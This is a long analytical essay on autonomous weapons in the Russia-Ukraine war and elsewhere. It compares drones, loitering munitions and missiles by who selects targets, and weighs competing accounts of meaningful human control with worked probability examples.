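The war between Russia and Ukraine has put more of this technology into use than any other conflict, and most of it takes over only after a pilot has chosen a target. The typical small attack drone sends video to a pilot, who flies it by radio, and jamming breaks that link. Trench Art quotes Jajcay, who served with a drone team and later wrote that he ended his deployment "a bit disillusioned" with such drones because they were so easy to jam.

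Terminal guidance helps drones hit their targets despite jamming. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks the software on to its image. If the link then fails, the drone keeps following that image and steers itself into the target. According to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news report, Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and Russia has also deployed the technology. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* reports that the software takes over in the last several hundred metres and can lock on to people as well as vehicles. The pilot identifies and selects the target, the software tracks and attacks it, and the pilot can no longer intervene once the link fails.

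The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. With it, one or two drones often did a job that had taken eight or nine. One company, The Fourth Law, already mass-produces a guidance module that it sells for $50 to $100.

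Those numbers come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers, not from a trial that compared similar drones under similar jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which is correct only if the starting rate was close to 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. A large gain is still plausible, because a drone that can keep flying without its link does not necessarily fail when it loses the link.

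Individual accounts support this. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* quotes a pilot of Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" his drone would have reached it without the extra guidance. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to reach whatever the pilot locked on to, even if what appeared to be a tank is something else.

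The software can also attack something other than the target the pilot chose. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle its operator had selected, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. According to the institute, both armies struggled to get machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt. Later reports are more favourable, although *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that people in the industry still said the software often needed improvement.

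### When the software finds the target first

Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, but pilots increasingly choose from what software shows them. CSIS reports that the range of automatic recognition has grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, or up to two in the best conditions. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator any more") (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a soldier who welcomed the change, saying that the pilot might not see the target at all, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it.

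The speed of the Ukrainian Hornet shows how little time a pilot may have to check a target. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, the Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $6,000, carries 4.5 kilograms and can strike at 200 kilometres an hour from more than 100 kilometres away. At that speed, it covers 300 metres in about five seconds and a kilometre in 18. The earlier an object is recognised, the more time the pilot has to check it, provided that the link holds. In a video that Ukraine's Azov Brigade published in April 2026, a red square marks a possible target before a Hornet hits a Russian truck. The footage is good evidence that Ukraine has used the drone in combat, but it does not show whether a person approved the target or the drone attacked it without approval.

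Ukraine's long-range drones are similarly hard to classify. According to the defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. For the final approach they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and software searches the live video for military equipment. A drone sent against one particular object is a homing missile with a camera, while one sent to hit whatever equipment it finds is closer to a Harpy. The ministry's description fits either, so the classification depends on the crew's orders for each flight.

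### Drones that search for themselves

Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets in this war. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communications parts an operator would need to control the drones. Observers also reported V2Us flying where radio links did not work, selecting targets independently, and using visual markings to stay in groups. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

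The missing parts show that the person's role ended at launch, but not who selected the target, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates may also lack an operator link. Evidence for selection has to come from the software or from what the drone did in flight, and its behaviour can mislead, since a drone that turns towards a vehicle may be following a target its crew had chosen. Given this uncertainty, CSIS's "likely" is about right.

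On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone tried to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia but hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. The Ukrainian military and its investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of New York Times reporting. Ruberry (2026) adds in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

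The investigators belong to one side in the war, although they worked from physical remains. Their finding, if correct, would put this drone in the same category as the Harpy, but with targets much less distinctive than a radar signal. The three people died because the drone failed to reach its target, so their deaths are not evidence that software chose to attack people, even though the phrase "fully autonomous drone kills three" may suggest it.

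Other reporting from 2026 denies that such weapons exist. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published some months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia came to light, drew on more than a dozen interviews and found no weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. The Decoder also reports that none of the AI applications in use covers the whole sequence from identifying a target to striking it. The disagreement is partly about wording. The Harpy, an older and simpler weapon, already fits Euromaidan Press' description if it is read literally, so the interviewees presumably had in mind a drone that can recognise many kinds of target in a cluttered landscape. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and the V2U wreckage and the July investigation are stronger evidence than a general denial, at least for Russia.

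The evidence for Ukraine is thinner. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully automated interceptor drones did not exist yet, but that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the idea in some devices. Azhnyuk, a manufacturer with products to sell, thought there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. Interceptors would mostly attack other drones, which makes them more like Phalanx than the V2U. Frontliner says that Russia's Geran-4, unveiled in 2026, can detect and strike targets on its own, but the unveiling does not show that it has been used successfully. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she considered hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.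 Both armies use terminal guidance widely, and Russia has probably sent out drones that choose targets, though nobody outside Russia has reliably established how many.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, was reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya. People often cite this as the first autonomous attack on human beings. A United Nations panel of experts discussed the case in a March 2021 report and credited the weapon with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The ICRC's position paper cites that paragraph of the report as one sign that militaries are moving from defensive autonomous weapons towards offensive ones.

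Sari objects that even if the panel was right, it did not establish that the munition developed its own targets, checked the quality of the intelligence and validated the targets on board. That is true, but the test is too strict, since a Harpy does none of those things and still selects its targets. A more serious problem is that the case supports a claim about what was on the battlefield in 2020, but very little about how people used it. The panel's phrase describes what a Kargu-2 could do, and a crew can leave a capability switched off. The phrase does not establish that a Kargu-2 found and attacked anybody in Libya without an operator choosing the target, or that anyone died in such an attack.

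### The weapons compared

The table uses the four functions named in 2014. "Shared" means that a person finds the target first and the weapon's sensor must then find it again.

| Weapon and use | Acquire | Track | Select | Attack | Person's part ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Machine | Nobody | Disputed | Machine | When the mine is armed |
| Homing missile fired at one radar | Shared | Machine | Person | Machine | At launch |
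| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | At launch |
| SPICE-250, assigned target only | Shared | Machine | Person | Machine | At release, or later if supervised |
| SPICE-250, substitute allowed (not yet a feature in 2019) | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | At release, or later if supervised |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Person, often prompted by software | Machine after lock | Person | Machine after link loss | When the link fails |
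| V2U, on the Ukrainian evidence | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | At launch |
| Kargu-2, if used as the UN panel described | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | At launch |

These weapons differ in whether a person has chosen a particular target by the time that person's involvement ends. The timing itself does not distinguish them well, since involvement ends at launch for both the homing missile and the Harpy. The column for attacking hardly distinguishes them either, because a machine carries out the final seconds of the attack in every row.

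A weapon's classification can change without anyone altering the hardware. A crew moves a homing missile closer to the Harpy's row by widening its release settings, and an air force could do the same to a SPICE-250 by rewriting its rules on substitute targets, once the software allowed it. This makes it hard to establish afterwards what kind of weapon someone used. Investigators could at least tell from the V2U's missing radio that no one was flying it. A drone that carries both a radio and recognition software may leave the same wreckage whether its pilot or its software selected the target, and the side that launched it usually holds the records that would show which did.

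## What it means for a person to control a weapon's function

A person can control a function without performing it. A crew that widens a missile's release settings, for example, decides how far the missile can search but takes no part in the search. A person controls a function to the extent that its result depends on their decisions and they know enough to bring about the result they want. Someone pressing buttons at random on a launch console has power over the missile but does not control it, because they have no idea what it will do.

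Control is also usually partial. A commander may determine which valley a weapon searches but not which vehicle it hits there, so the phrase "under human control" means little unless it is clear who controls which part of the result.

### Judgement, prediction, supervision and responsibility

Judgement means forming a view about what ought to happen, and a person can do that without any power to act on it. Suppose jamming blocks the commands sent to a drone but not the video it sends back. The pilot can see that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance and judge correctly that nobody should attack it, but cannot stop the drone from hitting it.

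Governments have begun to distinguish judgement from control, but they define the two differently. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes online talks in May 2025 at which the United Kingdom treated judgement as the ability to decide which action to take, and control as the means of intervening and limiting a weapon's effects. South Africa tied control to operating the weapon and judgement to the higher decision to authorise its use, so a general could exercise the judgement and a sergeant the control. Germany thought that control already includes some judgement. That seems right, because nobody can steer a weapon towards a result without a view of what the result should be. But a person can have such a view without having control, as the pilot in the ambulance case did.

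A person can also predict what a weapon will do without controlling it. Villagers who have seen a battery shell the same bridge at noon every day can predict the next strike, but they cannot affect it. To control a weapon, a user does need to predict what it will do, and the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) divides this prediction into knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. The crew of a Phalanx gun could know every rule in its program and still be unable to predict what it will fire at, because they don't know what will fly past the ship.

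Supervising a weapon means watching it operate while having the power to stop it. Suppose an operator is following an enemy aircraft, shown as a symbol on a radar screen, and the track jumps to an airliner. The operator has a working stop button and plenty of time to press it, but nothing on the screen gives the operator a reason to.

A person can be responsible for an outcome, in the sense of having to answer for it, without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and must answer for the result without controlling how the coin lands. A drunk driver may likewise be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink and drive. The distinction matters because officials sometimes cite responsibility to reassure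 people about control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. They could be responsible for a strike in this sense without having been able to change it.

### Three ways to control a function

The most direct way to control a weapon's function is to perform it, or approve it, every time. A pilot who flies a drone by radio selects each target, while the crew of a Phalanx in manual mode approves each selection. Both need time to think and information about the particular target and its surroundings. Whoever approves must also have a real chance to refuse, which usually means having some information besides the machine's recommendation. A remote operator also needs a working link, and control becomes less direct as the delay between a decision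 and its execution grows. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that this delay can run from milliseconds to minutes.

A supervisor lets the weapon proceed and steps in only to stop it. The ICRC says this requires awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening. The time available is easy to overestimate. If a weapon dives eight seconds after marking a target, and the operator needs three seconds to look at the image and four to decide, a command that takes two seconds to arrive will be a second late. An ICRC legal adviser therefore suggests, in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, that armed forces may need to run autonomous systems at human speed.

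Supervision also takes more people than it may seem. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed is the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. Three drones with one payload each would need seven people. Even a full crew can only prevent a bad strike, not make the weapon choose a better one, unless the crew can also take over the controls.

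The remaining way is to set limits before activation on the type of target the weapon may attack, the area and period in which it may attack, and the number of attacks. These limits need no communications link, so jamming doesn't defeat them. However, the user has to understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, and that place has to stay much as the user expects. A limit on target type works best when the status of that type is stable. A warship remains a military objective throughout a weapon's flight, whereas a bridge may lose its military importance once the enemy has crossed it. Users can also control the area itself, for instance by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warning signs on land.

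A hypothetical example shows how much area and time matter. Suppose that each square kilometre of farmland has two civilian vehicles moving at the start, that three more set out in each square kilometre every hour, and that a weapon's software mistakes one in twenty of them for a tank. A weapon confined to one square kilometre for 20 minutes encounters about three civilian vehicles and makes 0.15 wrong matches on average. Over ten square kilometres and two hours, it encounters about 80 and makes four wrong matches on average. Limiting it to one strike would cap wrong strikes at one but would not make that strike more likely to hit a tank.

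### How closely a person must consider each target

The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its representative Richard Moyes explained at an ICRC meeting in 2016 that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply violent force with no human control. He added that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not have control in any substantial sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be more than nominal.

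Moyes thought that control depends on technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and on accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the place where it is used. It also depends on a person judging and acting in time, and on a system that holds people accountable. What counts as an attack matters as much as what counts as meaningful control. One attack may include several strikes, but it must have limits in space and time. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would widen those limits until one human decision covered what would now be many separate attacks.

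Critics call "meaningful" vague, and Moyes replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states say what they require. That is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't settle how much control is enough. In his example, a commander sends a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in an area the commander knows. As the area grows, the commander knows it less well, and Moyes did not say at what point the commander knows too little.

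The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew a firmer line. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguished five arrangements:

| Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| A program selects and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
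| A program selects and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| A program selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

The verdicts are based on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they quickly settle on a coherent story and suppress doubt. An observer may see men loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles, or mistake a man shooting at a wolf among his goats for an enemy. If a computer has already proposed the target, an observer thinking automatically will probably accept it. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it needs time and attention.

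The reasoning supports requiring deliberation more strongly than it supports distinguishing between choosing a target from a list and approving a proposed one. A list may contain only one target, and Sharkey warns that operators may simply accept the top entry of a ranked list. Boulanin and colleagues count both arrangements as remote control if the person deliberates adequately about the specific target. Otherwise, they consider the weapon an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's levels but turn them into if-then rules, so that the required level depends on the circumstances.

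In the ICRC and SIPRI report, the answer also depends on circumstances, but the report starts from the effects of an attack. Users must be reasonably certain of those effects and exercise their own judgement and intention over the use of force. To achieve this, they combine limits on the weapon, measures in the surrounding area, and supervision. Experts at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 tested combinations on fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found none that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues think supervision or direct human control is probably always necessary when the targets are people, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. They accept that limits alone might be enough for attacks on objects in some narrow circumstances.

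### Whether the weapon responds to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on an influential theory from the philosophy of free will. It holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. A phobia does not respond to reasons in this way, because it keeps someone indoors even when they recognise a strong reason to go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to weapons and derive two conditions for control, each of which they consider necessary.

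Their "tracking" condition requires the weapon, together with the people and procedures around it, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It is unrelated to tracking a target. They explain the condition with hypothetical cases, an approach borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system that meets the condition would detect children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and it would hold fire if their presence gave its users a reason to.

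Getting the right results in practice is not enough for a person to control a weapon's function. In one reported case, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did it by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that had learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them would have the same flaw, even if it hit only tanks.

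Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one intended to misuse it.

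On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may have it under full control, because it does what the commander wants. They accept this odd-sounding consequence, since control does not guarantee good conduct. A bigger difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. They include the reasons of designers and legislators as well as users, so two people could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is under control.

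*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as a concept meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, situations in which nobody is responsible. That explains why the account puts so much weight on understanding. But avoiding such gaps is different from controlling what happens. For example, a person who tosses a coin is clearly responsible but doesn't control how it lands.

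### What the American standard requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not govern what people do in a given attack. A separate rule, listed alongside it, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

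The directive's wording does not tie the judgement to each target, and the rule applies to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones. The Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" can therefore be true only if the loop includes the decision to activate the weapon.

The directive's aim helps explain its flexible wording. The original 2012 version was meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), included harm to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. If a weapon reliably hits only what its users intend, this aim gives no reason to have a person look at each target. Varella records that at the talks in May 2025, the United States said that controlling a weapon is one way of complying with the law but not the only one.

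Flexibility makes sense for a gun that has to stop a missile within seconds, but it also lets the government using the weapon decide what is appropriate. NOTUS reported that President Trump had ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. A Senate bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't define those levels.

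### A munition sent into a valley

Suppose a commander learns from a drone flight that enemy tanks are somewhere in a wooded valley of 20 square kilometres, which the villagers left the day before. An hour later she launches a loitering munition. It may strike once, within 30 minutes, at any vehicle its software matches to a tank. An operator watches the video but has only eight seconds to call off the dive, and hills sometimes break the link.

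| Account | Is there enough control? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably | How well the commander still knows the valley |
| Sharkey | No | The software selects, and the operator has only a short veto |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Unclear | Whether the software responds to the right features, and whether the commander understands its limits |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Doubtful | Whether the limits make up for weak supervision |
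| US standard | Probably | Whether officials consider judgement at launch appropriate |

Changes to the case affect each account's conclusion differently. If soldiers sealed off the valley and confirmed that it was empty of civilians, the commander would have more control according to Article 36 and the ICRC and SIPRI report. Sharkey would still reach the same verdict, because the software would still select the target. If the software turned out to recognise tanks by the mud around them, the two philosophers would object even if it had performed perfectly so far.

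The main disagreement is over whether a user who knows the place must also look at the target. In an empty stretch of sea, knowing the place is plausibly enough, and Sharkey's position looks too strict. In the valley, the user relies on a belief that no civilians are present, which may be an hour out of date. If a farmer has come back for his tractor, that belief is false, and only someone who looks at the tractor will find out. Limits on the weapon's use can therefore replace looking at the target only to the extent that the user's knowledge of the place is reliable, and that knowledge tends to be worst where civilians live.

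### The shell that nobody can recall

We rightly say that a gunner who fires a shell at a crossroads controls the shot, because a different aim would have sent the shell somewhere else. This is true even though nobody can call the shell back. If the shell takes 45 seconds to arrive, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 625 metres in that time, so a bus that was out of sight when the gun fired may be on the crossroads when the shell lands.

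This is a problem for Sharkey's account, in which the necessary conditions for control include the ability to react to changes and to suspend the attack rapidly. The gunner deliberated about the target first, which is Sharkey's ideal arrangement, but meets neither condition once the shell has left the barrel. One could reply that the attack is the whole barrage, which the battery can stop after the first round, but this doesn't help when only a single shell is fired. A better reply is that the conditions apply only while somebody can still act. But then the commander who thought carefully before sending a munition into the valley might claim to have met them too. The problem does not arise under the US directive, because it does not apply to unguided munitions.

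The two cases differ in how much was still undecided when a person last acted. The ICRC points out that the user of an ordinary weapon chooses the specific target, time and place at launch, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive. With an autonomous weapon, all three are still undecided at launch. A missile fired at one known radar is like the shell in this respect, unlike a Harpy searching for any hostile radar.

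A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that artillery is often less discriminating than this suggests. A battery that shells a map square at night hits whatever is there, and a munition that looks for tanks in the same square might well kill fewer civilians. That is true, but the two users control different things. The gunner controls only where and when force lands, and the munition's user controls only the kind of target. Artillery therefore shows that a weapon can be under control even if it cannot be recalled, but not that careful thought before launch gives control over everything a weapon may do afterwards.

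### When control has to be exercised

The shell also shows that a person can exercise control before it takes effect. How far in advance they can do so depends on how quickly the relevant facts may change. Suppose that something that ought to stop an attack, such as a civilian arriving, happens at random about once every two hours. The chance that it happens at least once within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2). That is about 0.6 per cent for the shell's 45 seconds of flight, 22 per cent for the half-hour search of the valley, and 71 per cent for the two and a half hours that a Harpy can stay in the air.

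Governments and campaigners disagree about when people must exercise control, partly because they have different weapons and places in mind. At the May 2025 talks, according to Varella, Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before a weapon selects and engages a target, and Australia said that the law does not always require control at the same moment. Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of attack, not long before. Scholars are similarly divided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda argues commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, while Asaro insists on a human decision close to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that procedures guarantee it, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge the weapon.

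Whether the last human decision should come at launch or just before impact depends on the weapon, but it has to come late enough that the facts behind it are likely to hold until the strike. Boulanin and colleagues accordingly say that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, since designers cannot know who will be in the valley that day. The commander may know, but only for a while. If she can't keep the farmer out for half an hour, she has to shorten the search or make sure someone can see his tractor in time to call off the dive.

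## The argument from control over functions to control over force

The commander who sends a munition into the valley gives up the choice of vehicle when she launches it. In 2014 the ICRC moved from that sort of loss to a larger one with the word "consequently": if people lack control over a weapon's critical functions, they also lack control over the use of force. The statement did not spell out the steps in between, but later ICRC papers supply most of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

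1. To control a use of force is to settle who or what it strikes, when and where.
2. Selecting and attacking are the functions that settle those things.
3. In an autonomous weapon, both functions take place after activation, and the weapon's surroundings trigger them.
4. The user therefore does not settle who or what the weapon strikes, when or where, and may not know.

The opening premise and step 4 together imply that the user does not fully control the weapon's use of force. The two sides of the debate agree on more of these steps than one might expect.

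### Filling in the steps

The first premise applies the ordinary test of control to what a strike hits, where and when. It omits how much force to use, which the user largely decides by choosing the warhead. It also omits whether to use force at all, an omission that critics emphasize.

The premise that selecting and attacking a target determine the result is fairly safe. Sari points out that the International Criminal Court has defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Selection determines who or what is attacked, and the moment of attack determines when. If the target is moving, the timing also determines where, since a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour travels ten kilometres in ten minutes.

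The premise about timing comes from the ICRC's 2026 position paper, according to which, once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, data from its sensors triggers each strike on the basis of a generalised target profile. The United States, which considers existing law adequate for these weapons, describes them similarly. In a 2025 working paper that Sari quotes, it wrote that after activation such a system can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without the operator.

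A rule settles an outcome only when combined with the facts, so people do not settle the outcome merely by writing the rule that the weapon applies to input from its surroundings. As Sari points out, deciding that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

For the last step, the ICRC writes that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. The United States again gives a similar description in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), where one listed use of autonomy is to engage specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. But the United States does not conclude that anyone has lost control of force.

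Part of the disagreement comes from the words "who or what", which can refer to a particular object or to a kind of object. A commander who wants rocket launchers destroyed may care only that the weapon hits launchers, or she may care a great deal which launcher it hits.

### A worked example: launchers and lorries

In a hypothetical example, a commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers in an area that holds 10 of them and 1,000 lorries. Her weapon checks each vehicle once and matches 95 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of the lorries to its target profile. On average it makes 9.5 correct matches and 20 wrong ones, so only about 32 per cent of its matches are correct.

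If the area holds 20 lorries instead, the weapon makes 0.4 wrong matches on average, and about 96 per cent of its matches are correct. The weapon and the commander's decision are the same as before, but her decision now almost determines what kind of object the weapon will hit, which it did not when there were 1,000 lorries.

If a weapon recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for launchers, the share of its matches that are correct among L launchers and C lorries is 0.95L / (0.95L + 0.02C). With ten launchers, this share falls to 90 per cent at about 53 lorries and to half at 475. To bring it back to 90 per cent with 1,000 lorries, engineers would have to cut the rate of false matches from one in 50 to about one in 950.

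In 2019 the ICRC distinguished reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Tests on a range can establish the 95 and 2 per cent figures, but not which vehicles will be in the commander's area on a given afternoon. According to the same paper, the commander's uncertainty about the target, time and place of an attack grows as the environment or task becomes more complex and as the weapon gains more freedom to move.

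The example has so far assumed one check per object, vehicles that stay put and an enemy who does nothing. Relaxing those assumptions one at a time, starting from the favourable case, gives these averages:

| What changes | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10 launchers, 20 lorries, one check each) | 9.5 | 0.4 | 96% |
| The weapon checks every object ten times | 10.0 | 3.7 | 73% |
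| Eight launchers leave and 300 lorries arrive | 1.9 | 6.4 | 23% |
| The enemy sets out 30 convincing decoys | 9.5 | 28.9 | 25% |

A longer search gives the weapon more chances to misidentify the same lorry. The 73 per cent figure assumes that each check is independent and that one match triggers a strike. Real checks are not independent, because a lorry with a crane on its back will look like a launcher every time the weapon passes on the same side. The true share is therefore probably between 73 and 96 per cent.

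A commander's count can be right when it is made and become wrong when vehicles move. In an ICRC example, a weapon is meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, but similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. The launchers may also drive away, and if all ten do, every match the weapon makes will be wrong.

Deception is worse in one respect, because the enemy gains some of the control that the commander loses. An enemy who knows the target profile can partly decide where the weapon fires, and could place the decoys next to another force's barracks. Decoys fool pilots too. The ICRC mentions hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The 95 and 2 per cent figures came from tests in which, presumably,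 nobody was trying very hard to make the weapon fail.

Even with a 96 per cent chance that the weapon strikes a launcher, the commander does not know which one it will strike. Suppose it carries one warhead and attacks the first object that matches, and that two of the ten launchers stand beside occupied houses. There is then nearly a one-in-five chance that it strikes beside the houses. Any of the other eight launchers would have served her purpose, and she would have picked one of them if she had chosen the target herself.

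### Deciding to launch and setting limits

The most common objection is that a person still decides to launch the weapon. The ICRC also insists on this, in response to those who say the weapon makes a "decision". The decision to launch does give the user complete control over one outcome, because the user can ensure that the weapon strikes nothing by not launching it.

Activating a weapon gives much less control over the other outcomes. A gun like Phalanx can stay in automatic mode for a whole watch without firing, so the officer who switches it on has not even determined that there will be a strike. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the expert group, similarly says that merely activating a weapon might not constitute an attack. Whether or not this is legally correct, someone who thinks activation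 can fall short of an attack cannot easily also think that whoever activates the weapon thereby controls the attack.

A better objection is that the user also sets limits. The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), gave the example of a system programmed to operate only within certain geographic boundaries. If a stretch of sea holds one enemy warship and nothing else that could match the target profile, a user who confines the weapon to that stretch has in effect chosen the warship, leaving open only the exact time of the strike and the ship's exact position. The machine performs all four functions, but the user still controls nearly everything that matters about the force, so step 4 mostly fails in this case.

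The ICRC accepts that limits work in this way. It wants strict constraints on autonomous weapons because such constraints reduce the number of potential outcomes a user has to assess. They would have little point if losing control of the functions always meant losing control of the force.

A boundary determines what the weapon will not attack, and to people living outside it, nothing else about the weapon is as important. But a limit cannot select a target, so the commander in the example has ruled out every vehicle outside her area without deciding which of 30 vehicles inside it the weapon will hit.

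The United States suggests a way round this in its 2019 paper. A commander might identify an area, rather than the things in it, as the military objective, and use the weapon against the area to keep enemy forces out. A commander who covers a mountain pass would then have chosen the target, because the target is the pass. This description may be sound for some legal purposes, but it does not change what she has chosen. The weapon will still strike a bus that comes over the pass and matches the profile.

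### The comparison with soldiers

A colonel who orders a platoon to stop enemy vehicles on a road does not know which vehicle will come, when it will come, or which soldier will fire. By the reasoning above, the colonel does not control the platoon's use of force, yet armies have always treated this as normal command. According to Sari, NATO doctrine leaves the decision to engage entirely to the people doing the fighting when the situation is immediate enough. The United States adds that armed forces carry out their legal duties through a chain of command, in which no one person performs every duty. If a colonel can hand the choice of target to a private without losing control, it is fair to ask why handing it to a machine should be different.

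The ICRC's claim, however, was about human control, and when the private picks a vehicle, a human has picked it, even if the colonel has not. The same American paper points out that the law imposes duties on combatants and none on machines, which weakens the comparison. A private who is given the task of choosing targets also takes on part of the duty to choose them properly, but a weapon can't take on any of that duty, so it stays with someone who no longer chooses the targets.

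Soldiers also act on the purpose of an order, which a target profile does not contain. Suppose a platoon has orders to destroy any launcher it sees, and finds one that friendly troops have captured and are towing home. Even if nobody mentioned captured launchers, the soldiers will probably realize that the order does not cover this one, or radio back to ask. The weapon in the example would still match the launcher to its target profile.

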